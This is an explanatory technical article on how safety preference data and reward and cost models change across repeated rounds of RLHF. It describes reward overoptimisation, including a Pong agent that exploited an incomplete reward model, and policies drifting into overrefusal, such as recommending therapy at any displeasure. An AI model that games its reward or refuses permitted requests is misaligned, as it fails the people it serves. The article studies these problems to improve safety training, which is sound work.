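# How preference data changes over repeated rounds of safety training

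## What a round of safety training does and why it is repeated

In safety training, developers adjust a language model to refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. This work relies mostly on comparisons, in which the model writes two answers to the same prompt and a person or another model marks which is better or safer. Developers then use thousands of these marks to train the next version. The general method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and developers usually repeat it. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its open chat models, describes 14 weekly batches of labels, growing from 5,561 comparisons in the first to 249,356 in the last. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a Meta social chat model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general text on the field, treats RLHF as a continuing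 process in which developers keep revising the labels, test prompts, safety policies and scoring models.

A round of safety training consists of sampling answers, labelling them, retraining the models that score answers, and training the language model itself, which the literature calls the policy. From the second round on, the answers come from a policy that earlier rounds have made safer, so the labelled data changes even if nobody decides to change it. Anyone who runs these rounds needs to know whether that change does damage.

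### One round on two prompts

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes three rounds of safety training on Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and illustrates the work with a user who asks how to become a serial killer. A borderline prompt, by contrast, is a harmless request that looks harmful, such as "How do I kill a process that has frozen my computer?"

The policy picks its words partly at random, so two runs on the same prompt give different answers. In the example from Dai and colleagues, answer A refuses and mentions the legal risks, while answer B complies with a complete, well-organised response. For the frozen-computer prompt, suppose one answer gives the right command and the other declines to help with killing anything. A preference pair is two answers to the same prompt, with a label marking the better or safer one.

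Dai and colleagues had labellers mark each answer as safe or unsafe against 14 categories of harm, then rank the two answers once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness. On the serial-killer prompt, the refusal ranks higher for harmlessness and lower for helpfulness. That pair is mixed, because one answer is safe and the other is not. The frozen-computer pair is both-safe, because a needless refusal falls under none of the 14 categories, and only the helpfulness ranking gives a reason to prefer the useful answer. A pair of harmful answers is both-unsafe. Real labels are noisier than these examples suggest. Labellers agreed 66.53% of the time on safety and 69% on helpfulness, but only 61.65% when they combined both in a single ranking.

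The labels then train a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a score, r. Nearly all the work in this area links scores to labels through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is the logistic function of the score difference. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, which means minimising, over all pairs, the loss

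−log P(preferred answer beats rejected answer)

The loss is 0.05 for a pair that the model orders correctly by three points and 3.05 for one that it orders wrongly by three points. Training pushes the two scores in a pair apart with a strength equal to one minus the probability that the model gave to the labelled winner, so pairs that the model already confidently orders correctly hardly change it.

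The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to both changes nothing, and a raw score alone is not enough to tell whether an answer is safe. To address this, Dai and colleagues trained a second scorer, a cost model for harmfulness, on both the rankings and the safe and unsafe labels. They aimed for a score of zero to separate safe answers from harmful ones.

Training the policy comes last. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update raises the probability of answers that scored better than expected. The algorithm limits how far a single update can move the policy, which keeps one batch of abnormal scores from ruining it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves, making preferred answers more probable and rejected ones less probable relative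 to a reference policy. It does not use a separately deployed reward model, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. DPO still relies on the Bradley-Terry formula, but uses the policy's own probabilities in place of the reward model's scores.

Training with two scorers requires deciding how much weight to give each. Dai and colleagues maximised the reward subject to a limit on average cost, and raised the weight on cost whenever the average exceeded that limit. This makes refusal more likely on the serial-killer prompt. On the frozen-computer prompt, the result depends on whether the useful answer's helpfulness score outweighs any cost the model wrongly assigns to the word "kill".

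### The KL penalty and overoptimisation

Developers usually subtract something from the reward when the policy strays too far:

total reward = r − λ × KL(policy, reference policy)

The KL divergence compares the policy with a reference, normally the policy before this training began. It is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the natural logarithm of how many times more probable each answer is under the policy than under the reference. At a value of 2.3, the answers are typically ten times as probable as they were. The penalty can be very small. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an early Anthropic paper on such training, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) set λ to 0.001, and the divergence typically stayed below 100. The penalty therefore typically took less than 0.1 off a score, and a difference of 0.1 means that the higher-scoring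 answer is predicted to be preferred about 52.5% of the time. They thought that the penalty might be unnecessary.

Its purpose is to hold back overoptimisation, which is training that keeps raising the model's score after true quality has stopped rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this by replacing human labellers with a large "gold" reward model whose scores counted as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimised policies against those, and tracked both scores. The smaller model's score went on climbing while the gold score rose, flattened and fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that under reinforcement learning the gold score followed

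R(d) = d × (α − β log d)

where α and β depend on such things as the size of the reward model and the amount of data. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = exp(α/β − 1), so a larger β relative to α means that further training starts to hurt sooner. A KL penalty did not improve the best gold score within reach. It acted like stopping the run early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings, and *Llama 2* credits the penalty with steadier training and less exploitation of the reward model.

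DPO is not exempt. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same curve to methods of that family.

Nie and colleagues encountered the problem in a live product. On user traffic, the reward model scored their twelfth version above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, compared with the usual 50 to 65%. On internal traffic the figure was 43.7%, and in a live test the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9%. They now keep the win rate below 65%. They were training for engagement, not safety, but the mechanism doesn't depend on what the score is meant to measure.

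More labels allow the policy to move further, though not by much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of either the permitted KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Their experiments, with up to 300,000 comparisons, fit this closely. Ten times as many labels therefore justify only about 2.3 more units of divergence. The derivation assumes that whoever picks the pairs to label doesn't know which answers are good. A second round deliberately breaks this assumption, because its answers come from a policy that has already moved towards good ones.

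### Why the first labels run out

The historical evidence for fresh labels comes from video games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on comparisons between one- to two-second clips of behaviour, and normally kept gathering comparisons throughout training. In one ablation (an experiment that removes a single component), they gathered all the comparisons at the beginning, and the agents did badly. In Pong, a table-tennis game, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not score any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence. The earliest clips came from untrained agents, which presumably lose far more points than they win, so the reward model would have had many examples of lost points and few of won ones. Christiano and colleagues concluded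 that the reward model had captured only part of the true reward, and that the agent had maximised that part.

This demonstration is unusually clean because only the behaviour had moved away from what the labels covered. A program that knew the true score supplied the labels by a fixed rule, the tasks stayed the same, and every variant on the robot tasks had 700 labels.

The same happens with text. Training raises the probability of answers that were rare in the labelled set, so the reward model has to score answers unlike those it learned from. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, identify this divergence as the problem that repeated rounds address. In the serial-killer example, the first policy often complies outright, so the first round's labels include many pairs that contrast compliance with refusal. A round later, outright compliance is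 rare. The policy may instead refuse with a lecture, or give a cautious answer that still contains one dangerous detail, and the first round's labels include few pairs of that kind. Labelling more of the old answers would improve the reward model's fit on old answers. According to *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026), which gives the mismatch its own term in an error bound, collecting labels closer to the current policy can shrink that term. Labelled answers from the policy now in training are called on-policy data.

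Nie and colleagues measured the decay. A reward model trained on labels up to September 2024 had a ranking accuracy (the share of pairs it orders as the labellers did) of 72.5% on the September batch and 57.2% on the October batch. Guessing would give 50%. Adding October's labels to the training set raised accuracy on the October batch to 72.1%.

Fresh labels also make the dataset larger, so the benefit could come from quantity alone. To test this, Bai and colleagues trained one policy on about 44,000 comparisons of answers mostly from their starting model, and another on an equally large mixture that included answers from later, better policies. Crowdworkers preferred the second policy. The experiment covered only helpfulness, so it doesn't show whether fresh safety labels bring the same gain. The data from their weekly retrained policies contained 22,000 helpfulness comparisons and none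 about harm.

### Answers, prompts and labels change separately

A drop like the one between September and October has several possible causes, which people who discuss "drift" in preference data often fail to distinguish. The answers change because the policy has become safer. The prompts change because developers choose new ones. The labels change, even for identical answers, when the instructions are revised or when the labellers are new or more experienced.

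Changes to the prompts can offset changes in the model's answers. Dai and colleagues adjusted their prompt mix at the start of each round, and from the second round they added prompts from red-teaming, in which researchers try to provoke harmful answers. The share of harmful answers in such data could stay steady even if the policy had become much safer on the old prompts.

Label changes are easier to overlook. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their pool of crowdworkers changed during the project and probably improved, which makes early and late data harder to compare. Nie and colleagues deliberately kept their labelling guidelines nearly constant, but adjusted them after the twelfth version of their model began to overuse emoji.

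All three kinds of change occur together in *Llama 2*. Over its 14 batches, labellers rated more and more pairs as nearly equal. The report attributes this to improving answers, which is plausible, but over the same weeks the labellers also moved by design from simple prompts to complex ones, new labellers joined, and the existing ones grew more familiar with the task. The batch figures don't show how much each of these contributed. Running the old and new policies on the same prompts would isolate the change in answers, and having current labellers re-judge a sample of old pairs would isolate the change in labels.

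### The suspected chain

The worry about repeated safety rounds is that preference data becomes less informative about where harm begins as the policy gets safer, because both of its answers to a harmful prompt tend to be refusals. Reward and cost models trained on such pairs then become unreliable near that line. The next policy, trained on their scores, may drift into overrefusal, which means refusing requests it should answer or hedging until the answers are useless. Or it may keep a blind spot, a kind of harm that the scoring models misjudge because the labelled data contains few examples of it.

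A pair of refusals is less informative in the sense that it doesn't contrast a harmful answer with a harmless one. Its label can still reveal a good deal about which refusal people like better, because under the Bradley-Terry formula the outcome of a comparison is least predictable when the two responses have nearly equal scores.

Each link needs separate evidence, because any one can fail while the others hold. Red-teaming may keep harmful answers in the data even if the policy is safe on ordinary prompts. Developers may also keep the old pairs, as Nie and colleagues did when they trained a reward model on everything up to December 2024. That model still scored 74.2% on the September batch. Unreliable scores also do little harm when they apply only to answers that the policy never produces.

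The last link is the easiest to misread, because overrefusal has other causes. Early in their project, Bai and colleagues had policies that recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure at all. They blamed too much optimisation for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. They thought their labelling scheme made the problem worse, because crowdworkers picked the more harmful answer and so gave the policy no examples of a good reply to a bad request. A shortage of harmful answers in late rounds was not a cause. Refusals also don't have to keep increasing over successive rounds. In the data from Nie and colleagues, whose labellers were asked about false refusals throughout, the rate on internal traffic peaked above 30% in the fifth and sixth versions and had settled at around 20% by the fifteenth.

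## Measuring how the labelled data changes from round to round

Tracking every change in preference data takes several measures. For each round, a team can record the share of pairs in which both answers are safe, only one is, or neither is, along with how strong the preferences are, how often labellers agree, how one fixed model scores the answers, and which prompts it used. Most of this takes little extra work to collect during labelling, yet the most complete published round-by-round counts date from 2022 and 2023.

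### How many pairs still contain a harmful answer

Dai and colleagues (2023) had every answer labelled safe or unsafe, which makes their pairs easy to sort by type. Alpaca-7B generated the answers for round 1. Beaver-v1, the policy trained in round 1, generated those for round 2, and its successor, Beaver-v2, generated those for round 3.

| Pairs | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both-safe | 12,811 (41%) | 18,786 (62%) | 27,639 (83%) |
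| Mixed | 4,837 (15%) | 5,398 (18%) | 3,688 (11%) |
| Both-unsafe | 13,687 (44%) | 6,339 (21%) | 1,973 (6%) |
| All | 31,335 | 30,523 | 33,300 |

Because the total number of pairs hardly changed, the number with at least one harmful answer also fell, from 18,524 to 5,661.

The number of mixed pairs rose in round 2 and fell only in round 3, as simple probability would predict. If each answer to a prompt is harmful with probability q, independently of the others, a pair is mixed with probability 2q(1 − q), which is 18% when q is 0.9, 50% when q is 0.5, and 18% again when q is 0.1. A policy that starts out mostly harmful on some prompts therefore produces more mixed pairs before it produces fewer. A team that tracked only mixed pairs would have seen nothing unusual after two rounds, although both-unsafe pairs had already fallen by more than half.

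The formula also helps to explain why mixed pairs were scarce from the start. Counting each answer once for every pair it appears in, 51% of answers were harmful in round 1, 30% in round 2 and 11% in round 3. If all prompts had been equally likely to draw a harmful answer, mixed pairs would have made up 50%, 42% and 20% of the data. The actual shares were far lower because prompts differ. When q varies from prompt to prompt, the expected share of mixed pairs is

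2 × [mean q × (1 − mean q) − variance of q]

In round 1 the variance was large, which means the policy almost always answered many prompts harmfully and many others safely. By round 3 the variance had shrunk, and mixed pairs were rare mainly because the policy rarely gave harmful answers.

These percentages are less precise than they would be if the 30,000 pairs were independent. Dai and colleagues collected three to six answers per prompt and paired each answer with every other, which gave about six pairs per prompt. If a prompt has four answers, one unusual answer appears in three of the six pairs. The number of prompts, about 5,000 per round, is therefore a safer guide than the number of pairs for judging whether a change is larger than chance would produce.

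Totals for a whole project reveal little about how the data changed between rounds. Across all batches of the *Llama 2* safety data, 47% of pairs were both-safe, 18% mixed and 35% both-unsafe. Those totals could come from a stable mix over Meta's 14 weeks or from a steep change. Adding up the three rounds from Dai and colleagues gives 62%, 15% and 23%, which is close to the mix in round 2 but very different from those in rounds 1 and 3.

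### How much of the shift came from the prompts

The prompts in the three rounds changed almost as much as the pairs did.

| Prompts | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to safety | 1,448 | 1,480 | 1,501 |
| Safety-related, already solved | 379 | 1,449 | 2,471 |
| Safety-related, unsolved | 3,491 | 1,500 | 942 |
| From red-teaming | 0 | 464 | 636 |
| All | 5,318 | 4,893 | 5,550 |

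The share of pairs in which both responses were safe rose from 41% to 83%, but more than a quarter of the prompts in each round had nothing to do with safety. If those prompts always produced pairs of safe responses, and each produced as many pairs as the other prompts did, the share among safety-related prompts rose from roughly 19% to 77%. The increase for these prompts was therefore probably steeper than the overall figures suggest.

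The swap of unsolved prompts for solved ones is harder to deal with, but its possible effect can be roughly estimated by assuming that solved prompts, too, always give both-safe pairs. Round 1's counts then imply that about 10% of the pairs from unsolved prompts were both-safe. If the same 10% applied to the unsolved and red-team prompts of the later rounds, meaning the policy had learned nothing about them, the new prompt mix alone would raise the both-safe share to 64% in round 2 and 74% in round 3. The actual figures were 62% and 83%.

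We can't tell from the published counts whether most of the change came from the prompts or from safer training. A prompt presumably counts as solved because the current policy answers it safely. Many of round 3's solved prompts may be ones that Alpaca-7B would have answered harmfully, in which case that group grew because training made the policy safer.

Dai and colleagues added red-team prompts because similar attacks had succeeded against the latest policy. These prompts put harmful answers back into the data. Without them, the share of pairs with two safe answers would probably have been even higher in round 3.

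Anthropic's 2022 data is an extreme case, in which the harm-related prompts stopped coming. Bai and colleagues gathered their comparisons in three sets:

| Comparisons | Helpfulness | Red-team |
|---|---|---|
| First set, from the starting model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Second set, from rejection sampling | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online set, from retrained policies | 22,000 | 0 |

In rejection sampling, the model writes several answers to a prompt, here usually 16, and an existing preference model picks the best. About 95% of the harmlessness labels are for answers from the starting model. Collecting the online set took about five weeks. Harmful answers might well have become rarer in that time, but nobody was labelling them. A team that sees a drop in harmful pairs should first check that it is still asking for them.

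A useful prompt log records more than topic. Nie and colleagues track the user's goal, language, region and conversation length, and keep some of these within set limits. For example, no single chat character may supply more than 3% of the conversations. For safety data, the log also needs to record the harm category and the reason for including each prompt. Prompts chosen because the current policy fails on them should form a separate group, since what counts as a failure changes with the policy.

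### Giving every policy the same prompts

For Dai and colleagues' data, a small grid shows what a fixed set of prompts, answered by every policy, would add:

| Share of both-safe pairs | Round 1 prompts | Round 3 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 41% | not published |
| Beaver-v2 | not published | 83% |

Moving down a column changes only the policy, and moving along a row changes only the prompts. Writing S(policy, prompts) for the share in a cell, the whole rise of 42 points splits as

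[S(Beaver-v2, round 1) − S(Alpaca-7B, round 1)] + [S(Beaver-v2, round 3) − S(Beaver-v2, round 1)]

The first bracket is the effect of the policy, and the second is the effect of the prompts. For example, if Beaver-v2 had reached 75% on the round 1 prompts, the policy would account for 34 percentage points and the prompts for 8.

The split can also be calculated through the other empty cell, and because the answer may differ, reporting both splits is more honest than picking one. If Alpaca-7B had reached only 35% on the round 3 prompts, the change of prompts would have lowered the share by six points and the change of policy would have raised it by 48. If the splits disagreed in this way, the new prompts would be harder for the old policy than for the new one, as one would expect if prompts became "solved" through training.

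To prepare for the test, the team sets the prompts aside before the first round, keeps them out of training, and saves every policy. Each policy writes the same number of answers per prompt under the same sampling settings. These include temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words. Dai and colleagues sampled at temperatures from 0.001 to 1.2. Near zero, a model gives almost the same answer every time and can hardly produce a mixed pair, so a change in temperature could be mistaken for a change in the policy. One group of labellers judges all the answers in shuffled order under one set of instructions, without knowing which policy wrote which answer, so changes in labelling can't explain differences between the policies.

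If 11% of pairs are mixed, sampling one random pair from each of a thousand prompts would estimate that share to within about two percentage points, at 95% confidence. With two hundred prompts, the margin of error would be more than four points, about as large as the drop in mixed pairs between rounds 1 and 3.

Dai and colleagues came close to this test when they gave Alpaca-7B and all three Beaver policies the same prompts. Crowdworkers flagged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers as harmful, compared with 2.45% of those from Beaver-v3, the final policy. Since the prompts were the same, the policy did become much safer, and prompt selection cannot explain the whole shift in the pairs. But the evaluation doesn't fill the empty cells. Its prompts were not those of round 1 or round 3, and for its score plots each policy gave only its most probable answer, so there are no pairs to sort. The set also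 included a tenth of the prompts from each red-teaming phase. Researchers had found those prompts by getting harmful answers from Beaver-v1 and Beaver-v2, so these two policies probably look somewhat worse on this set than they would on prompts not selected against them.

The share of mixed pairs can be at most twice the share of harmful answers, which was 2.45% in the evaluation. In a fourth round with similar prompts and equally safe answers, at most about 5% of the pairs would therefore have been mixed.

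At that level, a fixed set of prompts also becomes less useful, because there is little harm left to measure. Adding a new dated group of prompts each round, and having the saved older policies answer them too, lets the comparison continue. Prompts that the team also trains on are a poor substitute. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) describes repeated training that uses the same 10,000 prompts to generate part of the data in each iteration. This keeps the prompts constant, but the later models have already trained on them, so a change in their answers may not carry over to prompts they haven't seen.

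### Preference strength and agreement between labellers

Pairs in which both responses are safe can differ a lot in how clearly one response is better. Labellers for *Llama 2* graded each choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better or unsure. Over the batches, the share graded "negligibly better or unsure" rose steeply and the share graded "significantly better" fell. Besides the harder prompts and the new labellers, longer answers may have contributed. The average length grew from 159 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the first batch to 259 in the last.

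The chart of these grades combines safety and helpfulness data, but safety work requires separate records of the two. A labeller comparing two refusals to the user who wants to become a serial killer, one curt and one that explains where to find help, may see no difference in harm but a clear difference in helpfulness. Near-ties on harmlessness are expected in a late round, when both responses in most pairs are safe. Near-ties on helpfulness as well would be more worrying, because such pairs would offer very little to learn from.

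In the *Llama 2* data, labellers agreed more often on pairs whose answers differed clearly. Falling agreement may therefore mean that the answers have become more alike rather than that the labellers have become careless. If labellers judge old pairs again and agree as often as before, but agree less on new pairs, the similarity of the new answers is the more likely cause.

For the safe and unsafe labels, plain percentages can even move in the wrong direction. Suppose that two labellers each mark half of the answers unsafe in round 1 and agree on 80% of them. In round 3 each marks 10% unsafe and they agree on 88%. This looks like progress, but two people who each marked 10% at random would already agree 82% of the time, simply because nearly everything gets the label "safe". Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

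kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the example, it falls from 0.60 to 0.33. The labellers have become worse at agreeing on which answers are harmful, the judgement the cost model depends on most.

These measurements require more than one label per pair, at least on a sample. Nie and colleagues had three people judge each pair in part of their engagement data, and found that single labels were too noisy to distinguish a trained reward model reliably from an untrained one. One label is unlikely to suffice for safety either, given how often Dai and colleagues' labellers disagreed about it, although safety is perhaps less subjective than engagement.

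Quality control can also keep agreement artificially steady. Dai and colleagues checked at least a tenth of every batch and accepted the batch only if they agreed with at least 90% of the labels they checked. This rule is sensible, but it sets a minimum level of agreement for accepted data, so the number of rejected batches is the figure to track.

### Scoring all rounds with one model

A scoring model can place every answer on a continuous scale, whereas labels come in a few coarse categories. Scores from different rounds are comparable only if the same model produced them. Bai and colleagues used their final preference model to score held-out helpfulness answers from each of their three sets, and found that the later sets extended further into the high scores. Dai and colleagues trained one reward model and one cost model on the data from all three rounds and applied them to all four policies.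 Alpaca-7B's answers were split almost evenly around zero cost. The answers shifted towards lower cost after the first round, fewer were on the harmful side after the second, and they shifted mainly towards higher reward after the third.

Nie and colleagues warn that reward scores are not comparable from one prompt to the next, because they often vary with length and the number of turns. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the two scores in a pair, so training does not hold scores for different prompts to a common baseline. When the mix of prompts changes, the average score can therefore rise or fall for reasons unrelated to quality.

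This weakens one piece of evidence in *Llama 2*. *Llama 2* plots a reward model's scores for answers to each batch's prompts, and takes the falling scores as a sign that the prompts became harder. The paper's instructions to labellers are better evidence of that.

A cost model suffers less from this problem, because the safe and unsafe labels make zero the dividing line between safe and unsafe scores. For a reward model, it is better to use the gap between the two scores in a pair, since anything the model adds to both scores because of the prompt cancels out. A team could, for example, record the share of pairs with a gap below 0.5, where the model gives the higher-scoring response at most a 62% chance of being preferred. A rise in that share would be consistent with more near-ties among the labels. If the gaps stay wide while labellers call more pairs equal, the model is probably responding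 to something that people don't care about.

Nie and colleagues count simple features in chosen and rejected answers, such as length, emoji and stock phrases, to see how the two groups differ. The same method would work for refusals. In an early round, a phrase like "I cannot help with that" should appear much more often in the answers that labellers rank as safer. Once it appears equally often in both groups, the model no longer learns to refuse from the labels, and the remaining differences, perhaps in tone or length, have more influence on what it learns.

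### Similarity and information content

Preference training tends to make a model's answers less varied, and *DIVE* (2025) reports that this loss of variety accumulates over repeated rounds. The two answers in a pair are therefore likely to grow more alike, even apart from any change in how safe they are. Bai and colleagues also worried about losing variety, and tried to prevent this by collecting answers from several versions of their policy at once.

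*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) proposes a direct measure of how similar the two answers in a pair are. A small language model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The cosine similarity of the two embeddings is close to 1 when the answers mean nearly the same thing, and the paper calls a pair "high information" if the similarity is below 0.8. The public release of Anthropic's data contained many more pairs of similar answers than UltraFeedback, a dataset with AI-written labels.

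This may matter less for training than the name suggests. Shen and colleagues trained reward models on high-information pairs and on the same number of random pairs. Choosing high-information pairs often helped a model with 350 million parameters but made little difference for models with a billion or more. A rise in similarity is therefore a reason to look more closely, but it isn't evidence of damage by itself.

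Similarity has a further weakness in safety data, because a single sentence can make an answer harmful. When asked about the ideal murder weapon, Beaver-v1 declined at the start and end of its answer but discussed suitable weapons in between. Such an answer might well score above 0.8 when compared with a plain refusal of similar length, even though the pair is mixed (one safe answer and one unsafe) and probably among the more instructive in the round. Similarity is more useful when the team reports it separately for both-safe, mixed and both-unsafe pairs.

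Shen and colleagues also measure how well a dataset tolerates wrong labels. They swap the preferred and rejected answers in a growing share of pairs and retrain. With 30% of the labels swapped, a reward model built on Llama2-7B kept 79% of its best accuracy on Anthropic's data, 85% on the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF and 93% on UltraFeedback. The tolerance is less surprising than it looks. If people prefer answer A with probability P and a share p of labels is swapped at random, A wins with probability

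p + (1 − 2p) × P

For P = 90% and p = 30%, that is 66%. The order stays the same but the margin shrinks, and the models in the experiment did become less confident. A late round with many near-ties starts with smaller margins, so the same amount of noise should hurt it more.

Their remaining measure is how much accuracy each doubling of the training data adds, which they find by training on growing portions of a dataset. Of the four datasets they tested, PKU-SafeRLHF showed the largest gains, between 2.4% and 4.7% per doubling. Size alone mattered little on a broader benchmark, where training on 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF gave better results than training on 140,000 from Anthropic's data. They recommend that dataset publishers report the gain from using the full dataset instead of a tenth or a quarter of it.

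Shen and colleagues compared finished datasets, not successive rounds, so applying their measures to rounds is an extrapolation. The gain per doubling seems the most promising measure because it can show when labelling effort was wasted, as when half of a new round's labels improve the scoring models as much as all of them do. It also takes the most compute, since every point on the curve needs another training run.

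### Filters that make the data look stable

Developers usually discard some pairs before training, and the change between rounds is often in the pairs they discard. Bai and colleagues let labellers state how strong each preference was, then dropped every comparison at the weakest level. Suppose labellers judge 10,000 pairs in each round, and the share at the weakest level grows from 20% to 50%. The training set shrinks from 8,000 pairs to 5,000, but the remaining pairs may look just as clear-cut as before, so anyone who sees only the published data misses the shift. *Llama 2* leaves out pairs in which labellers preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, so its figure of 18% for pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer also describes the data after filtering.

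Recent recipes filter preference data more strictly. For the safety data in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), the model writes four answers to each prompt and another model scores them from 1 to 5. The developers pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest, and keep the pair only if the best score is above 3 and the gap is at least 1. This removes prompts whose four answers are all equally good or all bad.

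A simplified case, in which every safe answer scores 5 and every harmful one scores 2, shows how repeated rounds would affect such a filter. If one answer in ten is harmful, about 34% of prompts yield a usable pair. If one in fifty is harmful, about 8% do. Every surviving pair is mixed in both cases, so the composition of the training set stays the same even though the supply of pairs falls by more than three quarters. The remedy is to count the prompts, answers and pairs entering and leaving each stage, and to sort pairs by type before any filter runs.

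Choosing the highest and lowest of four answers also inflates contrast compared with taking two at random. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) has a similar problem, because the team generated extra answers at higher temperature and deliberately picked dissimilar ones. The dataset contains 265,000 answers with safety labels and 166,800 preference pairs, many more than Dai and colleagues' collection. It also grades harm as minor, moderate or severe, which is useful for repeated rounds because harmful answers may become milder before they become rarer. But the answers came from models without any previous safety rounds, so the dataset can't serve as a later point in the same series.

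*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a dataset of over 100,000 preference pairs covering writing, instruction following and safety. The developers fix the composition of the safety pairs in advance, so that the preferred answer is always a refusal and the rejected answer is whatever the model itself wrote. They tried refusals written by people and refusals that the model produced under special instructions, and found that the human-written ones made the model refuse too much. If developers repeated this recipe with a model that was already safe, more and more of the rejected answers would also be refusals. The data would still appear to contrast good answers with bad ones, but it would teach the model to prefer one refusal over another. For data of this kind, the measure to track in every round is the number of rejected answers that are actually harmful.

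## Testing whether the reward and cost models still judge correctly

A reward model that orders only 60% of late-round pairs correctly may be failing, or it may be doing as well as any model could on answers that people find hard to separate. Ranking accuracy can't distinguish these cases, so we also need to measure calibration, which is how well what a score implies matches how often it turns out to be true. Calibration means something different for a reward model than for a cost model.

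### Calibrated gaps and a calibrated zero

The gap between a reward model's scores for two answers implies a probability that people will prefer the higher-scoring one. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that probability is 55% for a gap of 0.2 and 88% for a gap of 2. The model is calibrated if people agree with it that often at each size of gap.

For a cost model, zero must also mark the boundary between safe and unsafe answers. Answers with a cost near zero should be about as likely to be labeled unsafe as safe, and the share labeled unsafe should be higher when the cost is positive and lower when it is negative.

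Even a perfectly calibrated reward model has low accuracy on close pairs. If half of the pairs have a reward gap of 0.2 and the other half have a gap of 2, its expected accuracy is the average of 55% and 88%, about 72%. If a later round has four close pairs for every clear one, accuracy drops to about 62%, although the model's judgement is as good as before.

Scores can also become wrong while ranking accuracy stays the same. Multiplying every score by ten changes no rankings, but pairs with a gap of 0.2 now have a gap of 2. The model then predicts 88% agreement where people agree 55% of the time, and in PPO a trivial difference counts ten times as much against the KL penalty. Adding 1 to every cost also leaves the rankings unchanged, but it moves an answer whose correct cost is −0.5 to 0.5, which is on the harmful side.

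Policy training depends directly on these numbers. Dai and colleagues limited the average cost of the policy's answers to 0 in their first round and to −3 in the next two. A cost of −3 translates to about a 5% chance that an answer would be labeled unsafe. An average of −3 doesn't guarantee that every answer is this safe, because nine answers at −4 and one at +6 also average −3, and the one at +6 is almost certainly harmful.

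### How the cost model learns where zero is

The first term of the cost model's loss uses the labellers' ranking of the two answers by harm. Let a be the cost of the answer ranked more harmful, b the cost of the other, and σ the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). The term is −log σ(a − b). Like the reward model's loss, which has the same form, it depends only on the difference between the two scores, so it can't determine where zero lies.

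To fix zero, Dai and colleagues imagine a borderline answer to each prompt, exactly on the line between safe and harmful, and define its cost as zero. A safety label then works like one more comparison. An unsafe answer with cost C should rank as more harmful than the borderline answer, which has probability σ(C − 0), or σ(C). A safe answer should rank as less harmful, with probability σ(−C). Nobody has to write the borderline answer, because only its cost enters the formula. With s = +1 for an unsafe label and s = −1 for a safe one, the loss for a pair is

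−log σ(a − b) − log σ(s_a × a) − log σ(s_b × b)

For a mixed pair with costs of +2 and −2, this comes to 0.27. Raising both costs by 3 leaves the ranking term at 0.02 but increases the total to 1.34. Nearly all of that total comes from the safe answer now having a positive cost.

To see what happens when unsafe examples become rare, imagine sliding all the costs up or down together. The ranking terms don't change. Each safe answer pulls the costs down with strength σ(C), and each unsafe answer pulls them up with strength 1 − σ(C). The two pulls balance when

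sum of σ(C) over all labelled answers = number of unsafe answers

Training sets the overall level of the cost model's scores so that the average implied probability of harm matches the share of unsafe labels. In the data from Dai and colleagues, that share fell from 51% in the first round to 11% in the third.

Zero therefore keeps a definite position as long as some unsafe answers remain, but fewer examples determine that position. A safe answer with a cost of −5 pulls on zero with a strength of only 0.007, so thousands of plain refusals contribute little. Most of the influence comes from unsafe answers and answers near zero. With about four answers per prompt, each appearing in three pairs, the first round contained roughly 10,700 distinct unsafe answers and the third roughly 2,500. Those 2,500 are spread over 14 categories of harm, so some categories may have very few.

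The correct cost of an ambiguous answer also depends on what share of similar answers is unsafe. Suppose the cost model can't distinguish an answer from a group of similar ones. The safety labels put its cost at 0 if half the group is unsafe, and at about −2.1 if 11% is. The lower cost is right for answers that the newer policy writes on its own. It is too lenient if an attacker gets the policy to behave as it did before training, because harmful answers are then common again.

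A change to the training losses complicates comparisons between rounds. From the second round on, Dai and colleagues added a penalty of 0.01 times the squared score to the losses of both models, to stabilise training and help the models generalise. The penalty pulls scores towards zero. For example, if we ignore the ranking term, a plainly safe answer has a lower loss at a cost of −3 than at −5, but without the penalty the loss would be lower at −5. A gap of 2 between scores may therefore not have meant the same thing in the first round as in the second.

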